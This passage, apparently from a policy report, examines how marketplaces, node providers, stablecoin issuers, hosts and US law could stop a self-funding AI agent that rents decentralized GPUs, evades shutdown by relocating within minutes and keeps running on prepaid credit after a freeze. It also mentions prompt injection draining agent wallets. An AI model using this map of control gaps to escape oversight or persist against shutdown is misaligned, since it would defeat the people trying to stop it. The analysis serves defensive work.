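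Closing one lease also does little if the agent is running in several places. Akash Network recommends spreading important applications over several node providers so that they survive an outage. Investigators should look up the tenant's address on the blockchain to find its other active leases before asking the first node provider to act. This search won't find leases held under other addresses.

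#### What repeated closures achieve

Suppose node providers keep finding and removing the same agent. If it runs for an average time $D$ before each closure and needs a time $R$ to return, it is offline for this share of the time:

$$\text{share offline} = \frac{R}{D + R}$$

The table compares an agent that returns in three minutes with one that needs five hours to find a GPU:

| Time running before each closure | Offline if it returns in 3 minutes | Offline if it returns in 5 hours |
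|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.8% | 83% |
| 24 hours | 0.2% | 17% |
| 7 days | 0.03% | 2.9% |

A node provider that takes a day to act on a complaint barely affects an agent that can move in three minutes. Faster responses help, but even hourly closures would leave it running 95% of the time. Defenders can do more against such an agent by slowing its return, or by targeting something it can't replace in minutes, such as its wallet or its main customer account. Closures are much more effective against an agent that depends on scarce GPUs.

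Even a short interruption may stop a fraud in progress or give a victim time to change passwords. It also forces the tenant to sign a new transaction, which could give investigators another address or location to follow.

### Refusing an agent together

Node providers could keep an agent down for longer if they refused it together. Suppose that $k$ of them have a suitable machine free, and each has a probability $p$ of refusing the agent. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody bids is:

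$$P(\text{no bid}) = p^k$$

If each node provider independently has a 90% chance of refusing an agent, three providers would all refuse it 73% of the time. With ten providers, that falls to 35%, and with 50, to about 0.5%. In practice, providers that use the same list would make the same decision, so a widely used list would block the agent more often than calculated here. Joint refusal is still more promising for rare GPUs than for small servers, because fewer providers offer rare GPUs and the agent needs only one willing seller.

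Sharing a list of approved tenants among several node providers would be fairly simple technically, because Akash's pricing script already downloads its list from a web address. Deciding who belongs on the list is harder, because someone has to check every newcomer. Renting with a wallet would then start to resemble renting through the company marketplaces, where a customer must register first.

Whoever ran a shared list would also need a standard of evidence and a way for tenants to appeal. Otherwise, a competitor or a malicious complainant could get an honest business removed from every machine on the network. A node provider should at least be able to attach an abuse code to a closure and pass its evidence privately to other providers, because accusations and victims' details shouldn't be published on the blockchain.

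A node provider that refuses the agent also gives up about $32 a day for an H100, which a less careful competitor collects. AEP-86 could reduce this disadvantage if it excluded documented abuse from the completion rate and required participation in the shared list for its higher levels. Tenants who care about those levels would then have a reason to choose participating node providers. Unverified node providers could still accept the agent, so a shared list would work best where they have few of the machines the agent needs.

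## What can payment companies and token issuers stop?

Circle, the American company that issues USDC, can freeze an address's entire USDC balance with one transaction, though it normally waits for a legal order. An agent turned away by one node provider can try another, but all its USDC comes from Circle. Circle has no power over AKT, the token that pays for wallet leases on Akash, or over computing credit the agent has already bought.

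### Who handles the money on its way to the node provider

Suppose an agent sells market research for USDC and uses its own wallet to pay for an Akash machine. Its customer buys USDC on an exchange, a company that trades ordinary money for tokens, and sends it to the agent. The agent trades the USDC for AKT, converts the AKT into ACT (Akash's computing credit) and deposits the ACT in escrow. The node provider earns AKT and has to sell some of it to pay its electricity bill.

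| Party | What it can refuse | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's exchange | To send USDC to a particular address | Its own customers |
| A company that manages the agent's wallet | To sign a payment | Agents that hold their own key |
| The stablecoin issuer | To let an address send or receive its coin | Other tokens |
| An x402 payment processor | To process a payment for a seller | Sellers that don't use it |
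| The exchange that sells AKT | To open an account or complete a trade | Its own customers |
| The marketplace | To credit an account or sign for it | Akash leases signed by the tenant's own wallet |
| The node provider's exchange | To turn AKT into cash | Computing the agent has already used |

The exchange at the end of the payment chain can't recognise the agent's money by following tokens. Under Akash Network's specification, the blockchain pays node providers from a common vault, so they don't receive the tenant's own tokens. But the lease record links the tenant's address to the provider's, and an exchange could use it to question a provider that keeps serving a tenant involved in fraud. The exchange may also have verified the provider's identity, which would help an investigator who has only a wallet address and a web domain.

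A seller that accepts x402 payments can have a processor, known as a facilitator, check and submit them. Circle runs one that accepts USDC on the Arc, Base and Polygon blockchains. A facilitator handles each payment before it reaches the blockchain, so it can refuse an address it distrusts. But the seller can choose another facilitator or run the software itself. Circle also publishes a catalogue of services that agents can pay for. It could remove a seller from the catalogue, which would make the seller harder for agents to find but wouldn't prevent anyone from paying it.

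io.net's top-up depends less on a facilitator. *Agent Cloud* asks for a plain transfer of USDC on Solana, which isn't among the blockchains that Circle's facilitator lists. The payment company behind the bill could refuse to issue a payment address or to pass on the credit. Only Circle could make the transfer itself fail.

### How an issuer freezes an address

A stablecoin balance is an entry in a smart contract, and the issuer holds a key that can add an address to the contract's blocklist. The contract then rejects every transfer to or from that address. According to the policy of Circle, which issues USDC, the company can block an address on every blockchain where it issues its coins, but it can't block individual coins. A freeze therefore stops an agent from receiving or spending USDC at that address, but the agent can still transfer other tokens held there.

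Circle's policy allows it to freeze an address on two grounds. It may act when an address threatens the security of the stablecoin, for example after someone steals the key that creates new coins. It will also freeze an address to comply with a law or with an order from a court or government authority with jurisdiction over Circle. It lifts the freeze once that authority confirms that the order no longer applies.

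Circle's terms allow it to freeze a criminal agent's wallet without a court order, but its stated policy is to wait for one. According to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*, the USDC terms let the company block any address it believes may be tied to illegal activity, at its sole discretion. They don't require it to find out where anyone's USDC came from.

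Tether, which issues the larger stablecoin USDT, acts more readily. In 2023 it adopted a voluntary policy of freezing addresses on the US sanctions list, according to *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026). The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reports that Tether also grants some police requests made without a court order.

On 23 April 2026, Tether (2026) announced that it had frozen $344 million at two addresses after several US authorities shared information about them. By then the company had frozen more than $4.4 billion in total and worked with over 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries.

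| | Circle (USDC) | Tether (USDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | A court order or other legal demand | The same, plus some police requests and sanctions listings |
| Amount frozen, mid-2026 | At least 119 million USDC | About $4.7 billion |
| Destroys frozen coins and issues replacements | Told a court that it can't | Yes, $1.1 billion so far |

The ICIJ amounts in the table exaggerate the difference between the companies. Tether's figure is a running total that includes coins it has since destroyed, while Circle's is what was frozen at the time. Much more USDT than USDC is also in circulation. Even so, a gap this large fits the two companies' policies.

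Tether rarely unblocks an address. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether blocked 4,858 addresses holding over $2.24 billion in 12 months, and that it has unblocked only 3.6% of all the addresses it has ever blocked. The average is about $461,000 an address, though the two addresses in April would account for 15% of the money. An agent that spends $27 a day and keeps a few hundred dollars in reserve holds far less, so an overstretched police force may never ask for a freeze.

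### Legal orders and fast payments

A stablecoin transfer takes seconds, while a court order usually takes days or longer. On 1 April 2026, hackers stole about $285 million from Drift, a trading service on Solana. Noda (2026) writes in *Circle Had 6 Hours to Freeze $285M in Stolen USDC* that $232 million of it moved to Ethereum as USDC over six hours, through Circle's own transfer system. Circle didn't freeze the money. According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that a private company freezing users' money at its own discretion would create a "moral quandary".

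Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) defends this position, arguing that a company that can freeze anyone's money on suspicion can also do it for political reasons or by mistake, and that holders have little protection unless a court or agency has to be involved. Circle accepts that the tools for acting faster already exist. It wants lawmakers to create a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for issuers that intervene quickly under agreed rules.

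An issuer can freeze the wrong addresses even when it acts under a court order. On 23 March 2026, Circle froze 16 addresses at once under a sealed order in a US civil case. According to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026), they belonged to casinos, currency brokers and payment processors, none of which were under sanctions, and Circle gave them no warning. One address was part of a bridge, a program that moves tokens between blockchains for many unrelated users. Francis's *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash* reports that Circle unfroze one of the 16 within days. The case also shows that a private claimant can obtain a freeze, so a business defrauded by an agent might not need to wait for the police.

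A freeze doesn't return the money. ICIJ describes a Wisconsin man who lost about 381,000 USDC to a fake investment platform. When a county court ordered a freeze in August 2025, Circle complied immediately. In December a judge ordered the company to cancel the frozen coins and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle said it couldn't, and prosecutors filed a criminal complaint. Circle sought dismissal, arguing that it had no technical means of complying and that the court had lacked jurisdiction. The August order would have been enough for someone who only wanted to stop an agent. But a Milwaukee County detective told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases in which Circle refused a request or the order arrived after the money was gone.

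Acting quickly matters less against a self-funding agent than against a thief who is emptying an account. The agent has to keep paying for compute, and it may use the same address for months because its customers know it. An order that arrives after two weeks comes too late to stop what the agent has already spent, but it still cuts off the income that would have paid for the next month's compute.

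### What the GENIUS Act adds

The U.S. *GENIUS Act*, which became law on 18 July 2025, sets federal rules for companies that issue stablecoins in the United States. An issuer must be able to carry out, and must obey, any lawful order to seize, freeze or burn its coins or to prevent their transfer. The order has to come from a court or authorised agency under federal law, be open to appeal, and identify the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity". A federal judge therefore couldn't order Circle to freeze whatever a certain agent owns until someone had worked out which addresses the agent uses.

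Circle may have to build the ability that it told the Wisconsin court it lacked, because the definition includes orders to burn coins. A state court's warrant may fall outside the definition, but other laws can still bind Circle.

The Act also treats issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. They must report suspicious transactions, verify their account holders, and have the means to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law. They must also certify their compliance programmes (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

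None of these duties was in force in early December 2026. The Act takes effect 18 months after it was signed or 120 days after regulators issue final rules, whichever is sooner. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its rule in October, too late to bring the date forward. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) gives 18 January 2027 as the start date for both the rule and the Act. The OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking.

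The detailed duties on those subjects will probably come later. In April, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, and its sanctions office, OFAC, published a proposal that would take effect 12 months after they issue a final version, according to Mayer Brown (2026). If they issued it in December 2026, issuers would have until December 2027 to comply. Circle and Tether already freeze addresses under existing orders and sanctions rules, so investigators don't have to wait for the new rules.

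Under the April proposal, stablecoin issuers would need to be able to block transfers that involve them only through their smart contracts, but they wouldn't have to identify the parties (Orrick, *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026). *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies limited identity checks to people who deal directly with the issuer because they thought it unfeasible to check every holder. An agent paid in USDC by its customers would typically go unchecked. Circle could freeze the agent's money on request but couldn't tell the authorities who runs it.

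Exchanges are more likely to have a name on record. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) describes an August proposal to extend liability under the Act to exchanges. The Act itself forbids exchanges to offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless that issuer can and will obey lawful orders. This gives Tether, which is based in El Salvador, a reason to keep cooperating. The Act's definition of a service provider excludes transaction validators and developers of software that lets users hold their own keys.

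### A wallet with its own key and a wallet run by a company

An agent that holds its own private key can sign any payment from its wallet. The trade site Stablecoin Insider warns developers that such a key has no spending limit, and that an attacker can drain the wallet through prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them. The operator can't lower the agent's budget without its cooperation, unless the operator kept a copy of the key.

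In Circle's *Agent Wallets*, which are company-managed, the key exists as two shares, and a payment requires both. The agent sees neither share and requests payments through Circle's software, which checks each request against sanctions lists and the operator's rules before submitting it. Circle can't move the money without the user's authorisation.

The operator can cap each payment and the daily, weekly or monthly total, and can list the addresses that the agent may or may not pay. If the operator sets no limit, Circle allows 100 USDC a month, enough to rent an H100 for about three days at Akash's advertised price. A monthly cap restricts a self-funding agent much more effectively than the single-payment limits in Cloudflare's announced wallet, because agents pay for compute in many small payments.

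Setting or resetting a limit requires a one-time code that Circle says must come from a human. The code arrives by email, so it protects the operator only if the agent can't read that inbox. The limits count only USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC, although the wallet can hold other tokens. New rules also don't cancel permissions that the wallet granted earlier, so an operator who wants to restrict an agent should revoke those too.

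Circle can probably do more to these wallets than freeze their USDC. The wallets support tokens such as ether, Ethereum's own currency, which has no issuer that could freeze it. If Circle's systems must take part in every signature, as the two-share design suggests, the company could refuse to sign a payment in any supported token. A managed wallet also ties the agent to somebody's email address, which gives investigators an account to ask about and an operator who can cut the agent's budget. The agent can therefore fund itself only as long as that operator agrees.

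### Tokens without an issuer

A USDC freeze affects the marketplaces very differently, depending on what they accept.

| Marketplace | What customers pay with | Who can block the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Akash, from the tenant's wallet | AKT, converted into ACT | No issuer; an exchange can refuse to sell the AKT |
| Akash Console | Card or coupon | The card company or Overclock Labs |
| io.net | USDC or card | Circle or the card company; io.net |
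| Render, for rendering | Ordinary money or RENDER | OTOY, for jobs through its service; a payment company, for ordinary money |
| Dispersed | Card, gift card or similar | The card company or the Render Network Foundation |
| ASI:Cloud | Cryptocurrency, after free credits | Whoever runs the login; an issuer, if the token has one |
| Vast.ai | Prepaid credit | Vast.ai or its payment company |

Circle used to have more power over Akash leases, when tenants could fund them in USDC. Now it can act only before the agent converts its USDC savings. Akash's documented checks on creating ACT don't include a list of banned addresses.

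The people who run a blockchain can still add a ban. In 2022, token holders on Juno, a blockchain built with the same software toolkit as Akash, voted to confiscate one investor's tokens because they thought he had gamed a free distribution. In May 2025, validators on the Sui blockchain refused transactions from addresses that held about $160 million stolen from the Cetus exchange. Both cases involved large sums and a community that felt wronged. AKT holders would be less likely to agree to remove a customer that pays its bills, and a public vote would warn that customer.

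Validators could also act without a vote, but a few of them acting alone would achieve little. They take turns to propose blocks on Akash's blockchain, with turns in proportion to the AKT staked with them. If validators with a share $q$ of the turns leave out an agent's transactions while the rest include them, the average wait in seconds is:

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{6}{1-q}$$

If validators refuse to include the agent's transaction in 90% of their turns to propose a block, the agent waits a minute on average, rising to ten minutes if they refuse in 99%. To keep the transaction out permanently, validators with more than a third of the staked tokens would have to vote against every block that contains it. Even then, the agent's existing lease would continue, because escrow payments are automatic.

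A move to Solana could make it possible to freeze AKT. The creator of a Solana token can keep a freeze key for it, which is how Circle can freeze USDC there. If the Solana version of AKT has such a key, whoever holds it could freeze AKT in the same way. A regulator interested in Akash should check for a freeze key in the public record, which is open to anyone.

### How long a frozen agent keeps running

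ACT, an escrow deposit and IO Credits all survive a freeze of the agent's USDC. Suppose the agent has prepaid credit worth $K$ and other usable tokens worth $U$. Its compute costs $C$ a day, and it still earns $R$ a day in forms that the freeze doesn't reach. If $C$ is greater than $R$, it can keep running for this many days:

$$T = \frac{K + U}{C - R}$$

With $300 of credit, $180 in AKT and no income, the agent can pay for a $32-a-day GPU for 15 days after the freeze. If it still earns $16 a day, it can pay for 30 days. If its remaining income covers its costs, the freeze doesn't stop it.

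A freeze stops an agent much sooner if it uses USDC to buy model answers one at a time. The agent's server may be paid up for the month, but the agent can't buy the next answer, so it sits idle almost immediately. Investigators should therefore find out how an agent buys its compute before choosing between a freeze and a request to the machine's owner.

The harder requirement is knowing which address to freeze and having grounds to freeze it. A USDC transfer doesn't show whether a person or a program signed it, and running an AI agent is not in itself one of Circle's grounds for a freeze. An operator who had lost control of an honest agent would probably need a court order to get its wallet frozen.

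### What the payment record gives away

Someone who does have an address can learn a lot from it. Tether argues that public blockchains give investigators a visible trail, which cash doesn't, and Akash's record is unusually detailed. When anyone creates ACT, the blockchain publicly records the address that paid and the address that received the credit. Each payment to a node provider lists the lease, the tenant, the provider and the amount. If the tenant converts leftover credit back to AKT, the record also shows where the money went. A victim who paid a fraudulent agent might therefore be able to give investigators an address they can trace to the agent's machine.

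The specification also includes an optional note for each ACT purchase, which can hold an invoice or card receipt number. If the Console uses this note, an investigator could take the number to Overclock Labs and ask for the customer's details.

The public trail on io.net is shorter. Anyone can see a wallet send USDC to a payment address, but the spending after that appears only in io.net's own records. The company or its payment provider can still connect the wallet to a login, because it has to know which account to credit.

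Circle promises in its policy to regularly publish the addresses it has blocked. A seller that accepts several tokens could refuse to deal with any address on that list, which would extend a USDC freeze to payments that Circle can't block.

Moving between stablecoins, AKT and ordinary money often involves an exchange that has checked its customer's identity, but some exchanges are only programs on a blockchain and trade with any wallet without identifying its owner. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN, a US regulator, withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect identity data on smaller cross-border payments and to cover cryptocurrency. An investigator will be able to identify the node provider more often than the customer, because a business that pays for electricity and data-centre space needs ordinary money every month.

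## Who owns the data centres behind the nodes, and what can they do?

A node provider depends on other companies for its internet connection, usually for its IP addresses, and often for its building or even its servers. Any of these companies can take a machine offline, even if its provider is anonymous or ignores complaints. But they usually can't single out one tenant, so they may cut off lawful customers along with an agent.

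### How many machines are there?

Akash has about 60 node providers and a few hundred GPUs. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, an automated summary of a report by the research firm Messari, gives averages for the first quarter of 2026. indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a personal blog post, quotes Akash's data for 23 June, when tenants were using 119 of 249 GPUs. The undated counter in Akash Network's *Monetize Your Compute Infrastructure* is higher. These counts could all be right, because providers connect and disconnect machines all the time.

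io.net advertises more than 10,000 GPUs. Own Your Mind's *io.net*, a review on a site that holds Akash's rival token, puts the number verified each day at about 6,720, or 2% of the 327,000 registered.

Disruption Banking reports that Render has had up to 5,600 active GPU nodes since the network began, which isn't a current count. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that Render's community voted in April to admit Salad, a Utah company that rents out people's home computers. In *RNP-023 Approved*, Salad's founder, Miles, says the company has 60,000 machines active each day. The integration was only beginning when he wrote.

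| Network | Supply | Countries | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, early 2026 | 58 node providers, 334 GPUs | Listed provider by provider | Messari, through TokenPost |
| Akash, June 2026 | 61 node providers, 249 GPUs | Listed provider by provider | Akash, through indiebuidl |
| Akash, undated | 62 node providers, 452 GPUs | Listed provider by provider | Akash Network |
| io.net | About 6,720 GPUs verified daily | More than 138 | Own Your Mind |
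| Render, before Salad | Up to 5,600 GPU nodes since it began | Not stated | Disruption Banking |
| Salad | 60,000 machines active daily | More than 180 | Salad, through Miles |

Salad would supply most of Render's machines. Their owners are scattered across the world, but one company runs the service and keeps its existing customer accounts, so it could cut off an agent on any of those machines.

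The Akash totals don't show how the GPUs are divided among providers, but there are signs of concentration. According to TokenPost, average GPU capacity fell by 57.5% in the first quarter, from about 786 to 334, while the number of providers fell only from 63 to 58. Either a few large providers left or some of those that stayed withdrew many machines.

Akash's community-funded GPUs may also have earned about four-fifths of the network's revenue in February. indiebuidl quotes about $2,297 a day for that month, from the same series as the $4,950 a day that these GPUs earned in May. Based on Messari's figures, the whole network earned about $2,814 a day in the quarter that included February. This estimate is tentative because indiebuidl describes the series as revenue for the whole network.

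### io.net's false GPUs

io.net's early counts were badly inflated. In April 2024 the company was about to issue its token and was rewarding people who supplied GPUs, so there was money in making one computer look like many. This is called a Sybil attack. According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, the founder, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect.

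Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes people selling virtualised GPUs and using leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's public listing. io.net had recently reported more than half a million nodes, but verified 120,000 after running tests. Protos casts doubt on that number too.

The company added a test of whether each GPU was real. Active connections then fell from 600,000 to 100,000 according to CryptoRank, or to 10,000 according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024). Some genuine machines were also disconnected, because their owners had to restart and update their software before reconnecting.

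Own Your Mind describes today's stricter rules. A new machine must pass a 12-hour stress test and stay online for at least five hours a day, and its owner must deposit at least 200 IO tokens per chip, about $23 at the price on the same page. Someone registering 1.8 million fakes would have to deposit about $41 million and still pass the tests.

Inflated GPU counts make a network look harder to police than it is, because an agent can only move to GPUs that exist. io.net controls which machines may join and which jobs they receive. Own Your Mind concludes that the whole network would stop if io.net's servers went down, no matter how many countries the GPUs are in.

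### The companies beneath a node

Some node providers own the building their machines are in. Others use colocation, which means installing their own servers in someone else's data centre and paying for space and power. A third group rents servers from a hosting company and resells them on the marketplace. The hosting company can switch off a rented server remotely. A colocation company can cut the power or disconnect the network cable, though it can't normally log in to the machine.

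Equinix, one of the world's largest data-centre companies, has promoted Akash as an outlet for this kind of capacity. Its *Building a decentralized marketplace for infrastructure* mentions Equinix Metal, the company's service for renting whole servers, as a potential seller on Akash, alongside individuals with old mining machines. It doesn't describe a node in an Equinix building. In 2024 Equinix announced that it would close Metal at the end of June 2026, so anyone reselling those servers had to find another host. An upstream company can therefore remove nodes for commercial reasons unrelated to their tenants.

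Every node also needs an IP address, the number that other computers use to reach it. Regional registries allocate blocks of addresses to companies, some of which lease them to smaller hosts. Internet carriers deliver traffic to a block only while some network announces a route to it, and most carriers ignore announcements for blocks of fewer than 256 addresses. If the company that leased out a block takes it back, the machines keep running but lose their internet connection until the host gives them new addresses. An agent on one of them could no longer buy model answers or reach its customers.

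These dependencies also help investigators find a node. Akash Network publishes a record for each provider, with fields for a contact email, a declared country, a location estimated from the IP address, and the hosting company, though many fields can be blank. The example in the documentation is an unaudited provider with one gaming GPU and an American IP address, and no name, email or website. But it has a web domain, which leads to an IP address. The public registry lists who holds that address and where to send complaints.

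### How pressure reaches the node provider

Advin Servers, a small hosting company, gives customers 24 hours to respond to an abuse complaint and suspends the server if they don't. It says it has agreed with its "IP lenders" to act within a certain time. The lenders care because spam filters and security companies may block IP addresses with a bad reputation, and blocked addresses are harder to lease.

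Suppose a node provider rents a server from such a host, and an agent running on it sends phishing messages. A victim complains to the company that holds the IP address. That company forwards the complaint to the host, which forwards it to the node provider. The provider then has a day to work out which tenant was responsible and close the lease. Several tenants can share one address, so the provider may need the exact time of the message and its own connection records.

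Advin holds resellers responsible for their customers. It may give them extra time if they warn of likely complaints, but it may also act against a reseller's whole account if there is a lot of forbidden activity. A node provider could therefore lose every server it rents from Advin because of one persistent tenant. Based on Messari's figures, the average Akash provider earned only about $1,455 a month from leases in early 2026, so few would risk their hosting to keep one customer.

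The host's deadline can clash with Akash's rules. A node provider that has promised a tenant 30 days' notice would have to switch off the agent's software and leave the lease open. AEP-86 also gives a Level 3 provider 72 hours to acknowledge a critical incident, which would be too slow for such a host.

Even 24 hours is a long time on this market. With 43,540 new leases in the 90 days of the quarter and an average of 583 active at once, the average lease lasted:

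$$\frac{583}{43{,}540 / 90} \approx 1.2 \text{ days}$$

Many leases would therefore end before the deadline passed. A self-funding agent with regular customers is likely to stay longer than the average tenant, so a complaint has more time to take effect.

Hosts can also refuse lawful activity. Advin bans gambling sites and financial services involving lending, investments or foreign exchange. An agent that sold investment services could lose its server even if there were no evidence of fraud.

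#### Hetzner and Solana

In November 2022 Hetzner, the German hosting company used in OpenClaw's instructions, blocked servers running Solana's blockchain software under terms that prohibited cryptocurrency mining and related uses. About 1,000 Solana validators went offline, accounting for roughly a fifth of the tokens staked on the network.

Solana kept working because validators with more than two-thirds of the stake were still online, and the affected operators could move to other hosts. An agent running on a single Hetzner server would have stopped. Copies of a blockchain run on many computers at once, so the network can survive losing a large host more easily than an ordinary program can.

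Hetzner banned a type of software without needing evidence that any particular server had done harm. A host could ban Akash's node software in the same way. Its existing rules on cryptocurrency might not cover that software, because a node provider can rent out containers without mining or validating anything.

### Large GPUs and home computers

Large GPUs are easier to trace than ordinary servers because fewer places can house them. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than five times what an ordinary American household circuit supplies. It also needs a lot of cooling, so it is usually in a data centre with a known owner. A small server that runs an agent's control loop could be almost anywhere.

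Researchers already track the biggest sites. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists GPU clusters by owner, including 8,192 H100s at Yotta in India, and Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* is a similar dataset. Yotta's cluster has about 18 times as many GPUs as Akash's highest recent count. These indexes are less useful for finding a provider with one eight-GPU server or a single H100 card in a private workstation.

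Akash's provider records can help predict where an agent might go next, because they list each provider's GPU models and how many are free. If an agent needs eight H100s, an investigator could shortlist suitable providers and warn them before the first lease closes.

Akash is expanding into both enterprise data centres and homes. Own Your Mind's review of Akash describes a plan called Starcluster, which would put GPUs in enterprise data centres run by vetted operators. That would give authorities more identifiable companies to approach. In February, Akash Network announced Homenode, which lets people rent out gaming GPUs from home (*Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices*, 2026).

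#### What Homenode changes

Overclock Labs' *Client Engineering Q4 2025 / Q1 2026 Funding Proposal Part I* (2026) budgets $293,283 for labour on the first version of Homenode. Homenode hides the server and blockchain administration that node providers normally have to learn, and it adds support for home internet addresses. Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* (2026) lists the RTX 4090, RTX 5090 and RTX 6000 Ada as the first accepted GPUs.

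With a home machine, there is no data-centre company to ask for help, only the owner, the internet provider and Overclock Labs, whose terms Homenode users accept. An internet provider normally knows which household uses a connection, and a court may be able to order it to disclose the name. The provider can also disconnect the household, which would affect a family but probably few other tenants.

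Javed argues that if an attack or power failure takes out one region, home nodes elsewhere absorb the loss immediately. That may be true of the network's total capacity, but a program running in one home still stops when that home loses power, unless another copy is running or something restarts it elsewhere.

Homenode's hardware and purpose also limit what an agent could do with it. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, less than a third of an H100's, so by itself it can run only fairly small models. Javed describes Homenode as built for inference, which means running models to produce answers, and as support for AkashML, a service that sells those answers. An agent using Homenode this way would be AkashML's customer, and AkashML could cut it off without anyone finding the home computer that served it.

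Other home-computing companies also keep central control. *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reports that Far Labs, a company in Abu Dhabi, plans to split models across several home computers and use its own software to assemble the partial results into an answer. Switching off one home computer might achieve little, but Far Labs could refuse the customer's requests.

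### Checking the sellers

AEP-86, Akash Network's verification scheme, reveals different amounts about node providers depending on their level. Its specification lets a provider at Level 3, the lowest verified level, prove its identity with a business registration, a digital credential or ownership of a web domain. Domain ownership is weak evidence because domain sellers often hide the owner's name. Level 2 does not accept it, and Level 0, the most trusted level, requires a registered business.

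The checks on location also become stricter. Level 3 providers only declare where they are. For Level 2, an auditor compares that claim with the IP address and with how long data takes to reach the machine from several places. Level 0 requires an independent inspection of the data centre.

The scheme addresses the kind of fraud that io.net suffered. A provider controls its own machine and can make the software report hardware that isn't there, so auditors also run real workloads and measure the speed. Providers at Level 2 and above must publish a fingerprint of their inventory every day, or they can no longer bid on orders that require those levels.

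The bond that a Level 2 provider must post depends on its hardware. The starting rates in AKT are:

$$\text{bond} = 50G + 0.5V + 0.25M + 2S$$

Here $G$ is the number of GPUs, $V$ the number of virtual processors, $M$ the gigabytes of memory and $S$ the terabytes of storage. A server with eight H100s, 128 virtual processors, 1,024 gigabytes of memory and 10 terabytes of storage would need 740 AKT, or about $451 at early November's price. At Akash's advertised rate, the server would earn that back in less than two days. The bond for Level 0 is four times as large, or about a week's income. Losing the rating, and the customers who require it, would probably hurt a provider more than losing the bond.

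Auditors need approval from AKT holders and post bonds of their own, from 1,000 to 100,000 AKT. If two auditors' ratings of the same provider differ by more than one level, the blockchain cancels both ratings and freezes both bonds. The auditor keeps the identity documents, and the blockchain stores only a cryptographic hash of the evidence. An investigator who wants a provider's name should therefore ask the auditor as well as the provider.

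AEP-86 does not identify tenants. It also leaves unverified providers on the market, and tenants accept them by default unless they specify a minimum verification level. Token holders can vote to cancel all of a provider's ratings, but the provider can still rent to anyone who doesn't ask for one. An agent could choose among the unverified providers, who are least likely to answer complaints.

It is unclear whether the ratings affect bidding yet. Overclock Labs' *Core Engineering* (2026) requests payment for developing the scheme but lists only two other features in the network's latest major upgrade.

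### Choosing where to apply pressure

The companies furthest from the agent are often the easiest to find, but their controls are the least precise. By Messari's averages, an Akash provider has about ten active leases, so a host that suspended all of a provider's servers to stop one agent would also cut off about nine other tenants. A large provider could have far more tenants.

| Party | What it can cut off | Who else loses service |
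|---|---|---|
| Marketplace company, such as io.net | One customer's account | Usually nobody |
| Node provider | One lease | Nobody |
| Host that rents out the server | The server or the provider's whole account | The provider's other tenants there |
| Colocation company | Power or connection to the provider's equipment | All tenants on that equipment |
| Address lender | A block of addresses, often 256 or more | Everyone using the block, including the host's other customers |
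| Internet carrier | Traffic to a block or a whole network | Everyone who depends on that route |

Suspending a server could harm its lawful tenants more than the agent. A business may lose data it kept only on that server, while an agent with a copy elsewhere might move within minutes. Javed describes AkashGuard, a February 2026 hackathon project that already replaces failed deployments automatically. It checks every 30 seconds and may not be able to tell an abuse suspension from an ordinary fault.

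A complainant should therefore contact the marketplace company or node provider first, and include the IP address, port and exact time so that the right tenant can be identified. If the node provider doesn't answer, the complainant should contact the host next, because the host can set a deadline and may get a response that the complainant couldn't. Asking for a whole server or address block to be taken offline makes sense mainly when the harm is serious and continuing, or when the node provider is involved.

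## What does the law require of those who rent out compute?

No American law in force in late 2026 appears to generally require sellers of computing to check who their customers are. European law requires a host to act when it learns of illegal content, but not to identify its customers. Sanctions law can punish a seller for serving a prohibited customer even if the seller did not know who the customer was.

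### The American customer-identification proposal

The United States came closest to a general duty on 29 January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It proposed that sellers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented servers, storage and networks, should verify their foreign customers. The bureau was writing about hackers, but its reasons also fit self-funding agents well. Attackers rent American servers, then quickly move to replacements, and the foreign resellers they use may keep no record of the attackers' identities.

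The proposal rests on two presidential orders, one issued by Donald Trump in January 2021 and the other by Joe Biden in October 2023, according to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. Trump's order covers identity checks and lets Commerce restrict accounts linked to malicious foreign customers or to countries with many of them. Biden's order required American sellers to report foreign customers who train large AI models and to make their foreign resellers check identities too. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept his own, so Commerce could still finish the rule on basic identity checks.

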